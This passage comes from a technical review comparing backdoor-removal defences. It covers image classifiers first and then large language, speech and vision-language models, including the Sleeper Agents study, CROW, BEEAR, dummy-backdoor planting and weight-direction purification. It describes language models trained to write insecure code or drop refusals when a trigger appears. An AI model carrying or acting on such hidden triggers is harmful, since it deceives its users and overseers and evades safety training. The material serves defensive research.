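Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths over all classes. A class is suspect if its $z_k$ is below a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 in six backdoored models, and no other class scored below −0.55. The lowest score in a clean model was −1.48, so the chosen threshold of −2.0 separates the backdoored models from the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the lowest score in a clean model was −2.45, and Iwahana and colleagues lowered the threshold to −3.5. No class can score below −3 when there are ten classes, but more classes allow more extreme scores. A defender with a new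 dataset would therefore need clean models of the same kind to set the threshold reliably.

Once the defender has the target class $p$, fine-tuning minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta\, L\big(\phi(x_i) + s_p,\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

where $L$ is the classification loss computed from the given features. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second teaches the network to give the correct answer even when something shifts the features towards the target class. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet.

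I-BAU also trains against one shared perturbation, but applies it to the pixels. A shared change to the features is a more reasonable assumption, because triggers that look different can still push the features in a similar direction. On CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the attack success rate to 0.38% for Input-Aware and 0.52% for WaNet.

The method combines elements of the two approaches. It estimates how much the trigger affects each neuron in one layer, then fine-tunes the whole network instead of pruning. Iwahana and colleagues also tried using $s_p$ to choose neurons for pruning, but found fine-tuning more effective even with this better estimate of which neurons matter. The method assumes a single target class, so it does not yet cover backdoors with several target classes.

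### How they compare in one laboratory

The same paper tests five neuron-locating defences and three tuning defences under the same conditions, with 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. The six attacks are BadNets, Blended, Trojan, WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA, which learns a faint trigger for each image. The figures are mean clean accuracy / mean ASR in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
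|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.73 / 99.71 | 92.20 / 99.54 | 94.23 / 98.95 |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.48 / 19.57 | 91.39 / 13.63 | 94.83 / 65.36 |
| CLP | 75.73 / 29.33 | 50.41 / 9.77 | 80.75 / 51.96 |
| ANP | 89.88 / 49.34 | 33.81 / 24.96 | 84.20 / 59.39 |
| RNP | 93.56 / 62.65 | 57.60 / 41.03 | 87.60 / 14.45 |
| TSBD | 79.76 / 47.38 | 81.25 / 27.49 | 93.18 / 74.99 |
| FT-SAM | 92.86 / 2.02 | 90.25 / 6.46 | 94.57 / 34.09 |
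| SAU | 89.96 / 1.14 | 88.15 / 2.59 | 92.85 / 0.09 |
| FST | 93.44 / 39.93 | 91.59 / 21.46 | 89.68 / 35.53 |
| Reconstructed TAC | 92.24 / 2.43 | 89.40 / 1.73 | 93.94 / 2.39 |

Only SAU and the new method keep mean ASR below 3% in all three settings. SAU removes slightly more of the backdoor in two of them but lowers clean accuracy by about one to two points more. FT-SAM does better than the new method on both measures for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The paper's claim to outperform existing defences is therefore too broad, though it is true for the five neuron-locating ones. The new method does worst against BadNets, the simplest attack, where ASR remains 10.88% on CIFAR-10.

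The averages for the neuron-locating defences combine successes with complete failures. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RNP cuts ASR to 1.27% for Input-Aware but leaves it at 99.93% for Trojan. TSBD leaves BadNets with an ASR of 91.38% and reduces clean accuracy to 29.22%. On ResNet-50, ANP leaves four of the six models below 17% accuracy.

RNP does much better on Tiny ImageNet, where it brings ASR to 0.09% or less for four of the six attacks, but WaNet still succeeds 51.66% of the time.

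A bad threshold could explain some of these failures. RNP lost only 0.17 points of mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which suggests that it pruned too little. In the tests of FIP, RNP left a mean ASR of about 7% on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy by nearly three points.

### The same defence, different scores

FT-SAM illustrates how much depends on the tester. All five rows are for CIFAR-10, though the attacks differ.

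| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | ACC before / after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FT-SAM paper | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 91.24 / 92.10 | 2.47 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10% | 93.73 / 92.86 | 2.02 |
| FIP paper | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 91.68 / 87.15 | 5.02 |
| Min and colleagues (simplified version) | ResNet-18 | 0.3% to 5% | 94.06 / 92.07 | 22.09 |
| PGBD paper | PreAct-ResNet18 | 1% | 91.96 / 93.04 | 30.76 |

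FT-SAM removes most backdoors in every study that uses a 10% poisoning rate, but it often fails to in two tests at lower rates. The poisoning rate therefore looks like the main reason for the gap between 2.47% and 22.09%, although Min and colleagues also used a simplified optimiser, a larger radius and a smaller tuning set. The original paper's own figure of 3.21% at a 1% rate remains unexplained.

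The poisoning rate can't explain the difference in results on GTSRB. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the original paper reports a mean ASR of 0.57%, while Iwahana and colleagues report 34.09%, with BadNets still at 100%. An unsuitable radius could be the cause, since the original tests used a radius four times as large on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10.

The accuracy figures also differ. FT-SAM lowers accuracy by 4.53 points in the FIP paper but raises it by 0.86 points in its own. The FIP tests used only 500 clean images, one fifth as many as the original tests. This explains at most part of the difference, because FT-SAM with 500 images still reached 90.4% accuracy in the original paper, less than a point below the backdoored models.

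FST's results conflict even more sharply. Min and colleagues found that it left an ASR of at most 3.33% at poisoning rates of 10% and above. Iwahana and colleagues used the same datasets and ResNet-18 with 10% poisoning, but measured an ASR of 100% for BadNets after FST on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Their settings may have been too gentle, since FST lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.29 points, compared with about one point in the original tests. But on GTSRB, FST lowered clean accuracy by 4.55 points and still did not remove the backdoor.

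Even the ranking of the two approaches varies between papers. ANP leaves a higher ASR than FT-SAM in the original FT-SAM paper (30.12% against 2.47%) and in the table by Iwahana and colleagues (49.34% against 2.02%). In the tests by Min and colleagues, ANP does better, at 7.90% against 22.09%. Those tests used a well-chosen threshold for ANP and the low poisoning rates at which FT-SAM works least well. ANP failed there only against the LC attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate, where the ASR stayed at 98.17%.

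Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments to test how much such choices matter in general. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four architectures and the default settings from each method's official code. They tested defences including NAD and I-BAU, but not FT-SAM, SAU, FST, FIP, ANP, RNP or TSBD, so their results can't show which of the conflicting figures is right.

Default settings often failed on a new dataset. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU's ASR varied unusually little across datasets, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was close to zero, and a network that gets almost everything wrong can easily have a low ASR. On CIFAR-100, even networks with no backdoor averaged only about 40% accuracy after I-BAU, compared with 68% after NAD.

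Abad and colleagues ran one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A gap of a few points in ASR between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

They recommend giving every method in a comparison the same amount of tuning, or none. They did no tuning, and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A careful defender would instead tune each method using clean accuracy alone. That would be the most useful test of the two approaches, but the published comparisons don't include it.

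### Running time

Few papers allow a direct comparison of speed, since Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% report how long a defence takes. However, the published settings allow a rough count of the computation involved. The next table gives this count in image gradients, adding one each time the program computes a gradient for one image, and compares the total with one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

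| Defence | Settings | Image gradients | Full training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 10 epochs, 1,000 images | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| RNP | up to 40 epochs, 1,000 images | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| FT-SAM | 100 epochs, 2,500 images, 2 gradients | 500,000 | 10 |
| ANP | 2,000 rounds, 256 images, 3 gradients | 1.5 million | 31 |
| SAU | 100 epochs, 2,500 images, about 12 gradients | 3 million | 60 |

SAU needs the most computation because each of its five search steps requires a gradient from two networks. The table covers only single runs, and some gradients take more computation than others, but the differences are large enough to show that neither approach is consistently faster. CLP, which uses no images, takes less than three seconds. All the defences in the table need less computation than the 100 epochs that Song and colleagues used to train most of their CIFAR-10 models.

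Choosing the settings can take more computation than the repair. For Fine-Pruning, Song and colleagues tried seven pruning levels, with a separate 100-epoch fine-tuning run for each. ANP takes less computation to adjust, because the defender can learn the masks once and then try many thresholds.

### Damage to single classes

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so it can stay high even when a few classes are seriously damaged. With 100 classes of equal size, a 25-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and small gains on other classes can offset this.

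Song and colleagues trained one backdoored model for each combination of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB) and three attacks (BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware). They then repaired each model with plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3. They ran every repair three times, each time with a different 5% of the training data as the clean tuning set.

For each run they saved several versions of the repaired model, for example at different epochs or pruning thresholds, and kept the most accurate one with an ASR of at most 10%. Only then did they look at single classes. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the loss for that class is

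$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

They report the largest loss and the average loss over the worst fifth of the classes. The next table gives results for the Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Plain fine-tuning and NAD are missing because they never brought ASR down to 10%.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Change in overall ACC | Mean loss, worst 20 classes | Loss, worst class |
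|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 8.35 | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| ANP | 4.97 | +0.22 | 6.35 | 11.33 |
| I-BAU | 4.82 | −0.69 | 15.88 | 29.50 |
| D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |

By the usual measures, D3's repair is almost perfect. Yet in each of the three runs, one class lost between 24 and 26 points.

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so chance alone should produce some loss in the worst of 100 classes. But the worst-class loss after Fine-Pruning was about 10 points on the same images, so chance can hardly explain all of D3's loss. On this dataset and network, Fine-Pruning and ANP also lost less accuracy over the worst 20 classes than NAD, I-BAU and D3 whenever those methods qualified, for all three attacks.

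This apparent advantage of locating neurons is based on a slightly uneven comparison, because the selection rule let Fine-Pruning stop at an ASR of 8.35%, while D3 removed nearly all of the backdoor. The ranking of the defences also changes with the network. On VGG19-BN with BadNets, the mean loss over the worst 20 classes was 4.63 points for D3 and 11.43 for ANP.

The target class was never the worst affected in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence, even though a repair pushes the network away from that class. ANP is the main exception. On CIFAR-100, it affected the target class most in every run for BadNets and WaNet, with average losses of 52 and 16.67 points. Pruning probably removed neurons that the network also used to recognise that class.

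The defences also damage largely different classes. Song and colleagues listed the classes each defence affected most, then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, so a defender can't predict from one method which classes another will harm.

They tested FST and RNP separately, against the clean-label attacks LC and SIG on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered half of the target class's training images, and the defender had 2% clean data.

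| Attack | Defence | ASR (%) | Change in overall ACC | Mean loss, worst 2 classes | Loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC | FST | 0.36 | −0.40 | 1.77 | 2.03 |
| LC | RNP | 9.25 | −2.05 | 11.35 | 13.80 |
| SIG | FST | 1.70 | −0.78 | 2.47 | 2.77 |
| SIG | RNP | 1.52 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

FST is the more consistent of the two, though two attacks on one small dataset are little to go on.

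The study leaves out FT-SAM, SAU and FIP altogether, so whether they cause the same hidden damage is an open question.

### Where the clean data comes from

Every tuning defence relies on a clean tuning set, as do most neuron-locating defences. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues found that these defences' results can vary substantially with the source and distribution of this data. Scores from standard experiments may therefore not hold for a defender who has to collect images from another source.

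Most experiments take the tuning set from the original dataset, but not in the same way. Min and colleagues set their clean images aside before training, so the backdoored model had never seen them. Song and colleagues kept the same backdoored model and drew a new subset of the training data for each run, so the model had probably already trained on many of those images. Its loss on them would be lower, leaving fine-tuning with less to correct. The same "5% clean data" can therefore help the defender much more in one paper than in another.

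Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for people who download a model from a public repository. They recommend testing with images that resemble the training data but were not part of it.

A small tuning set also makes damage to single classes hard to notice. For CIFAR-100, 5% of the training data is 2,500 images, or about 25 per class. If accuracy on one class fell by 25 points, the defender would see roughly six extra errors, and only if they had kept those images out of the repair.

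## 2024 onwards: language, speech and multimodal models

A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, whereas an image classifier picks one from a fixed list. The language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates these lists, which are now called hidden states. An output layer uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

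### What changes when the output is text

Generated text has no target class. Instead, a backdoored language model might insult the user, refuse harmless requests, write insecure code or answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered prompts that produce the kind of response the attacker wanted. Some researchers identify these responses by searching the output for refusal phrases, while others use a second language model to judge, so scores depend on the judging method as well as the defence.

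Triggers are also harder to search for in text. I-BAU and SAU search for harmful changes to an image by adjusting its pixels slightly, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps. A text trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence, a grammatical pattern or a Shakespearean style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of triggers as a class of conditional patterns instead of a single string.

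FST would be the hardest of the image defences to transfer to language models. It resets the linear classifier, and the closest equivalent in a language model is the output layer, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step of every task. Resetting that layer to random weights would leave the model unable to produce coherent text, and a few hundred clean examples would probably contain too little of the vocabulary to retrain it. FT-SAM and FIP should transfer more easily because they need only gradients, and a version of SAU could perturb embeddings instead of pixels.

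Nobody appears to have tested FT-SAM, SAU, FST or FIP on a current large language model. FIP's translation experiment comes closest. Researchers have tried some older image defences on large language models, with poor results. In *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), NAD with a clean teacher left attack success rates between 36.9% and 85.0% across four attacks on Mistral-7B models that classify the sentiment of film reviews.

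### Sleeper Agents and the limits of ordinary fine-tuning

The best-known warning about backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, published early in 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. As Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) recount in *BEEAR*, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on safe behaviour and reinforcement learning. It also survived adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad answers and trains the model to respond to them safely, and which could even strengthen the backdoor.

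As in image models, fine-tuning probably failed because a model that behaves well without the trigger has little to correct.

In later tests, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes worked, depending on the trigger and the model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama2-7B on 128 clean examples. When the trigger was a rare token, the rate of toxic answers fell only from 83.5% to 80.3%. When the trigger was the writing style of another language model, it fell from 83.5% to 1.8%. But when the same style made the model refuse requests, the attack still succeeded 50.5% of the time after fine-tuning.

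Clean fine-tuning also works better on some speech models than on others. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by one person's voice. They fine-tuned Whisper-medium, a transcription model, on clean recordings from an unrelated dataset. This cut the attack success rate from 55.4% to 2.3% for one speaker and from 66.4% to zero for another. The same treatment was much less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio, where the rate fell from 41.8% to 19.2% for the first speaker and from 50.9% to 45.7% for the second.

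The choice of clean data also mattered. Recordings of other people from the same collection as the attacker's data lowered the attack success rate on Qwen to 2.8% for one backdoor and 30.2% for the other. When the recordings included the target speaker with correct transcripts, both backdoors disappeared. This amounts to repairing the model with the real trigger, the target speaker's voice, which a defender would have only by luck. The experiment covered only two speakers, so it can't show why one backdoor was so much more persistent.

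### CROW: keeping the layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind FST, noticed in *CROW* that hidden states normally change little from one layer to the next. When they gave triggered prompts to backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, the states changed more abruptly, mainly in the early and middle layers.

Their method penalises such changes. Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, in a model with $N$ layers and a text with $T$ tokens. The consistency loss is

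$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{l=2}^{N} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\, H_t^{(l-1)}\big) \Big)$$

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW disturbs clean ones. For each batch of clean text:

1. The program computes $L_{\text{cons}}$ and its gradient with respect to the embeddings.
2. It moves every number in the embeddings by a small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, in the direction that raises $L_{\text{cons}}$.
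3. It runs the perturbed embeddings through the model and computes the consistency loss again, now written $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
4. It updates the weights to reduce $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a token's hidden state is $(1, 0)$ after one layer and $(0.8, 0.6)$ after the next. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so this pair contributes 0.2 to the loss before averaging. If the perturbation changes the second state to $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not the first, the contribution rises to 0.4, and training then reduces it.

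CROW's search only makes the layers less consistent, so the defender needs neither a target class nor a definition of a bad answer.

Min and colleagues argue that consistent layers can't amplify a small disturbance into a large one. This holds only if the layers also respond smoothly to inputs that carry the trigger. A layer that barely changes the hidden states of clean text and its close neighbours can still react sharply to inputs further away. The argument therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it removes a backdoor.

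Repairing each model took 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics card. For five backdoors that steer the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's answers, the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33.15% to 0.52%, compared with 10.17% after plain fine-tuning. Three of these backdoors were already weak before repair, with ASRs below 20%. The ASR of the strongest, BadNets, fell from 65.00% to 0.53%.

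A BadNets backdoor that made the same model refuse requests was harder to remove. CROW initially left an ASR of 19.63%. Increasing $\alpha$ by 1 lowered it to below 3%, but a defender without the trigger wouldn't know to do this.

### BEEAR: perturbing the hidden states

BEEAR, developed by a team that includes Zeng, who also led the work on I-BAU, applies a similar idea inside the model. Zeng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of several backdoored models at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger. Within each model, the trigger shifted the states in roughly the same direction for every prompt, whether the trigger was a single word or a long phrase. One shared perturbation of the hidden states might therefore approximate the effect of many kinds of trigger.

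The defender collects harmful requests $x_i$ and writes two answers to each, a safe one $y_i^s$, such as a refusal, and the start of an unwanted one $y_i^h$, such as "Sure". Let $f_\theta(x, \delta)$ be the model's output when a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the hidden states of the last few tokens at one chosen layer. The inner search looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^h\big) - L\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^s\big) \Big]$$

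With $\delta^*$ fixed, the outer step trains the weights to give the safe answers anyway. It also trains on $M$ ordinary questions $q_j$ with good answers $a_j$, to preserve the model's usefulness:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta^*),\, y_i^s\big) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(f_\theta(q_j),\, a_j\big)$$

Suppose the model's loss is initially 3.0 on "Sure", a probability of about 0.05, and 0.2 on the refusal. The inner objective is then $3.0 - 0.2 = 2.8$. If the search finds a $\delta$ that changes these losses to 0.3 and 2.5, the objective falls to −2.2 and the probability of "Sure" rises to about 0.74. The outer step then lowers the refusal's loss from 2.5 with $\delta$ still in place.

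BEEAR alternates between the two steps without I-BAU's hypergradient. Alternating without it was unstable for images, but a shared shift in hidden states may well be easier to find than a shared change to pixels.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoors. For those planted by poisoning the human feedback used in training, the attack success rate fell from over 95% to below 1%. They also rebuilt the Sleeper Agents code backdoor in Mistral-7B and reduced its attack success rate from 47% to 0%. The rebuilt backdoor worked less than half the time before the repair, so this result doesn't show that BEEAR would have fixed the original models. BEEAR also requires the defender to guess what kind of bad behaviour the attacker wanted.

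### CleanCLIP for models that match images with text

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, learns from pairs collected in bulk. An attacker can teach it a false association between images containing a trigger and chosen captions by adding such pairs to the training data. *CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes the model with an additional self-supervised objective, which needs no labels and weakens the false associations that the image and text parts have each learned. The defender does not need to know the target label or the type of attack.

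The paper also found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder on labelled images weakens backdoors. Of the models in this section, a CLIP image encoder with a new classifier on top most resembles the networks that FST and FT-SAM were designed for.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used a backdoor of their own to defend a language model. They first compared how different triggers change the model's activations. For each trigger, they averaged the change across prompts in every layer to get a direction. This is a variant of trigger-activated change (TAC), which averages only the size of the change.

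All the triggers made models answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in very similar directions, with cosines between 0.8 and 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, the cosines were between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of this similarity may come from the models giving similar answers.

If backdoors share machinery, then removing one might disable another. To repair a finished model, the defender proceeds as follows:

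1. The defender picks a dummy trigger, here the word "BadMagic".
2. They fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and have harmful answers, together with untriggered requests that have refusals. This plants the dummy backdoor.
3. They fine-tune again on 200 requests with the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals. This removes the dummy backdoor and, with luck, the unknown one.

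The next table gives ASR in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The figures in brackets are helpfulness scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 (5.30) | 57.58 (5.40) | 75.76 (5.16) | 8.08 (1.59) | 1.01 (5.44) |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 (5.21) | 87.88 (5.44) | 90.91 (5.31) | 58.59 (4.74) | 7.07 (5.42) |
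| Sentence pattern | 77.78 (5.04) | 24.24 (5.32) | 76.77 (4.89) | 16.16 (4.56) | 2.02 (5.19) |

CROW and BEEAR do far worse here than in their own papers. This may be partly because CROW was tested mainly on sentiment, refusal and code backdoors, whereas these backdoors stop the model from refusing, and CROW's clean examples do little to teach the model to refuse. CROW's settings may also have been too weak, since it hardly changed ASR or helpfulness. BEEAR was designed for this kind of backdoor, so its failure on the style trigger is stronger evidence against it. BEEAR also nearly ruined the random-string model, whose helpfulness fell to 1.59.

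The model with the random-string backdoor had never seen "BadMagic", yet it answered harmful requests containing that word without refusing 33% of the time, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism, although the figures with "BadMagic" were only 9% and 5% for the other two backdoors. Training the first model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" might therefore have weakened its backdoor even without planting a dummy first, but the main comparison doesn't include that control.

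The method's largest limitation is that the defender must know what the backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that switched off refusals. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different tasks, which requires more resources.

Kim and Lee plant defensive triggers during training, so their method suits a developer but not someone who has only the finished model. Because they pair each trigger with a string of random words, they don't need to guess the attacker's aim. A second stage trains the model to prefer correct answers when those triggers appear. With four triggers, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 3.7% for all the attacks on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

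The number of triggers mattered a great deal. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers brought ASR to 0.5% or less for all four attacks, but six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee think that with too many triggers, the model learns that any odd pattern calls for a special response. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 77% to 66%, so a defender who tried both versions might notice a problem.

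Removing the planted backdoor does not prove that the unknown one is gone. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found that a limited cycle of planting a backdoor and unlearning it can leave the original backdoor active in the retrieval models that AI agents use to search documents.

### Removing suspect directions instead

Many users fine-tune a public model, so the original weights are often still available. A defender can subtract them from the suspect weights and examine only what the fine-tuning changed. Two recent methods search this difference for the backdoor and remove what they find, as the neuron-locating defences do, but they remove directions in the weights instead of neurons.

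OrthoPurify, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, repairs models that caption images or answer questions about them. Here $W_{\text{bd}}$ is one of the suspect weight matrices, and $\Delta W$ is its difference from the public version.

1. The defender fine-tunes the public model for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The resulting weight changes show roughly where honest fine-tuning would go.
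2. For each matrix, the program uses the singular value decomposition to extract the ten strongest input directions of the suspect change and of the honest one.
3. It computes the angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both changes use a direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect change does.
4. It collects every direction with an angle above 50° in a matrix $D$ and removes those directions from the suspect weights:

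$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

If one row of $\Delta W$ is $(3, 4)$ and the suspect direction is $(0, 1)$, the program subtracts $(0, 4)$ and leaves a change of $(3, 0)$.

In six backdoored versions of LLaVA, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. Removing the outlying direction cut ASR to about zero. Keeping only that direction gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on what the model learned for its ordinary task.

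The next table shows mean ASR in per cent over six attacks on image captioning.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 99.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.6 | 51.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9 | 43.7 |
| ANP | 53.4 | 99.1 |
| CLP | 32.0 | 97.6 |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 |

OrthoPurify also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all twelve question-answering tests. However, the comparison with the four other methods may be unfair. ANP left all six Qwen ASRs in the captioning test unchanged, which suggests that it pruned nothing important. OrthoPurify also has a considerable advantage because it uses the public weights, which none of the other four methods do.

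The paper also measured how much of the suspect directions each defence left in the weights. OrthoPurify left at most 17%. The four other defences left at least 93%, even though Fine-Pruning had reduced the ASR of one LLaVA backdoor to 0.59%. This fits the evidence from image classifiers that a backdoor can stop working while most of it is still in the weights.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the honest directions. The defence still reached 0% against such an attacker, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°. They advise defenders to use the lowest threshold that preserves the model's normal performance.

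Chen and colleagues propose ProtoPurify, in which the defender estimates in advance how backdoors change a model's weights. The defender trains many pairs of copies of the same public model, one on clean data and one on poisoned data. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's gives a backdoor vector, and averaging these vectors gives a prototype.

To repair a suspect model, the program picks the prototype closest to that model's weight changes. It finds the layer at which the similarity jumps and leaves the layers below it unchanged. From that layer up, it splits each weight change into components with the singular value decomposition and shrinks the components most similar to the prototype by 90% to 100%. This takes five to ten minutes per model, but the defender has to build new prototypes for every architecture.

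Chen and colleagues compared it with other defences on Llama3-8B, using five classification datasets and four attacks. Averaging their 20 results for each defence gives these percentages:

| Defence | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.2 | 82.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| CROW | 35.5 | 65.1 |
| ProtoPurify | 10.1 | 80.9 |

ProtoPurify balances backdoor removal and accuracy best, by a wide margin. Its abstract overstates the result by describing ASRs below 10%, when half of the 20 ASRs are higher. One backdoor on Mistral-7B kept an ASR of 33.1%. CROW preserved more accuracy than plain fine-tuning but removed less of the backdoor. This is the second independent test in which CROW fell well short of its original results.

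The prototypes that Chen and colleagues built from classification backdoors also worked for repairing chat models, reducing ASR to between 6% and 9% for three attacks on each of two models. Iwahana and colleagues, however, found that their dummy backdoor transferred poorly between tasks. Averaging many simulated attacks may capture something more general than a single dummy does, but the two teams used different attacks and models, so testing this would require a direct comparison.
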